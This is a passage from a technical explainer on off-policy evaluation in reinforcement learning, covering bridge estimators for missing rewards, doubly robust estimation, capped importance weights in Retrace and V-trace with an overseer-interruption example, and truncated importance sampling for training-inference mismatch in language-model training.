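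The bridge method doesn't use inverse weights, which can become extreme. In simulations with 20 to 80% of rewards missing, it had the smallest errors of the five methods tested. One of the others was a version of Wang and colleagues' weighting, which they had designed for dropout rather than missing rewards. The researchers also removed some of the rewards from the hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis. The bridge method also had the lowest bias on these records. A method based on policy ratios gave meaningless results on them because the recorded treatments overlapped too little with those of the policy being evaluated.

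The bridge method still requires that every possible reward have some chance of being recorded and that next states carry enough information about the rewards. It can't help when an emergency stop hides the next state as well as the reward. A trainer who deletes finished episodes has an easier problem, because the outcome is available when the episode is deleted. Recording each episode's return and the reason for deleting it would make shadow variables unnecessary.

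### Combining weights with a model

A doubly robust estimator combines keep weights with a model that predicts the missing returns. Let $x$ be what the log records about every episode, including deleted ones, let $K$ be 1 if the episode was kept and 0 otherwise, and let $m(x)$ be the predicted return. The estimate is the average of

$$m(x) + \frac{K}{k(x)}\,\big(R - m(x)\big).$$

The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the keep probabilities are correct. An example is the gamble with 90% of losses deleted, assuming the log shows which episodes lost. If the model wrongly predicts 0.2 for a loss but $k = 0.1$ is correct, the weighted errors cancel the mistake and the estimate is 1/3. If the trainer wrongly believes $k = 0.5$ but the model correctly predicts 0, the estimate is again 1/3. With both mistakes, it is 0.41.

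If the trainer deletes every loss, $K$ is always 0 for those episodes and only $m(x)$ remains, so the estimate is only as good as the model's prediction. The same is true when a learner bootstraps past a cut and has never seen what follows it. An unrecorded cause of the deletions can also make both the predictions and the keep probabilities wrong. Wang and colleagues list doubly robust methods among the main approaches to off-policy evaluation, but note that researchers have seldom studied how these approaches perform with missing data.

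### Capping the weights

A common way to control extreme weights is to cap them, which accepts some bias in return for less noise. Retrace and V-trace, two methods for learning from another policy's data, do this at every step. Goodall and colleagues explain that the effect depends on where the cap applies. V-trace multiplies each step's prediction error by a capped ratio:

$$\min\!\Big(C,\ \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho(a \mid s)}\Big)\,\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big).$$

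This cap changes the values the learner converges to. A separate cap limits how strongly later errors affect earlier estimates, which reduces noise without changing the final values. Retrace sets its cap at 1 and is still unbiased under certain conditions.

Armstrong's state with rewards of $-1$ and $-3$ shows what the cap in the formula does. If the overseer forces $b$ 90% of the time, $a$ occurs in 5% of episodes and its importance ratio is 10. The learner's estimate converges to the value that makes the average weighted error zero.

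| Cap $C$ | Learned value | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | −2.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −2.82 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −2.67 | 0.46 |
| 5 | −2.33 | 1.51 |
| 10 or more | −2.00 | 5.26 |

A low cap on the importance weights makes them less noisy but moves the estimate back towards the value under interruption. This bias is largest where the overseer intervenes most often, because the ratios are largest there.

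A biased estimate can still lead to the right choice. In the gamble with 90% of losses deleted, capping the keep weight at 5 instead of 10 gives an estimate of 0.44, so the learner still prefers the sure reward of 0.5. It gambles only if the cap is below about 3.3.

### Capped ratios in language models

Developers of language models cap policy ratios even when no overseer has intervened. One program writes the responses and another computes the updates. The two use the same parameters, but differences in rounding and the order of calculations give each token slightly different probabilities. If $p$ is the probability in the training program and $q$ the probability in the writing program, the exact correction is $p/q$. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that this ratio equals

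$$p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token.

In one model that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged 7.07, but its square averaged 9.2 million because of rare, extreme disagreements. The factor $1-p$ shrinks most of these disagreements. Even so, the upper limit on the squared error from noise was more than twenty times as high with the exact correction as without any weights.

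Truncated importance sampling replaces the ratio with $\min(p/q, C)$. The same disagreement can produce very different ratios. If $e^{\varepsilon} = 11$, the ratio is 6 for a token with $p = 0.5$ but 1.1 for one with $p = 0.99$, so a fixed cap of 2 would act only on the less certain token. Yu and colleagues use the cap $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where the trainer chooses the constant $\lambda$. This cap tightens as the model becomes more confident, which spreads the bias more evenly. It gave the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks for each of three models.

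Some systems drop tokens whose importance ratio falls outside a set range. This is another form of deletion, because whether a token is kept depends on the probabilities the two programs assigned to it.

*AIS* (2026) adjusts the strength of the correction during training, aiming to apply it only when the reduction in bias outweighs the added noise. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that capping or dropping extreme ratios sometimes delayed the collapse of training but did not prevent it, and recommends adjusting the learning rate instead.
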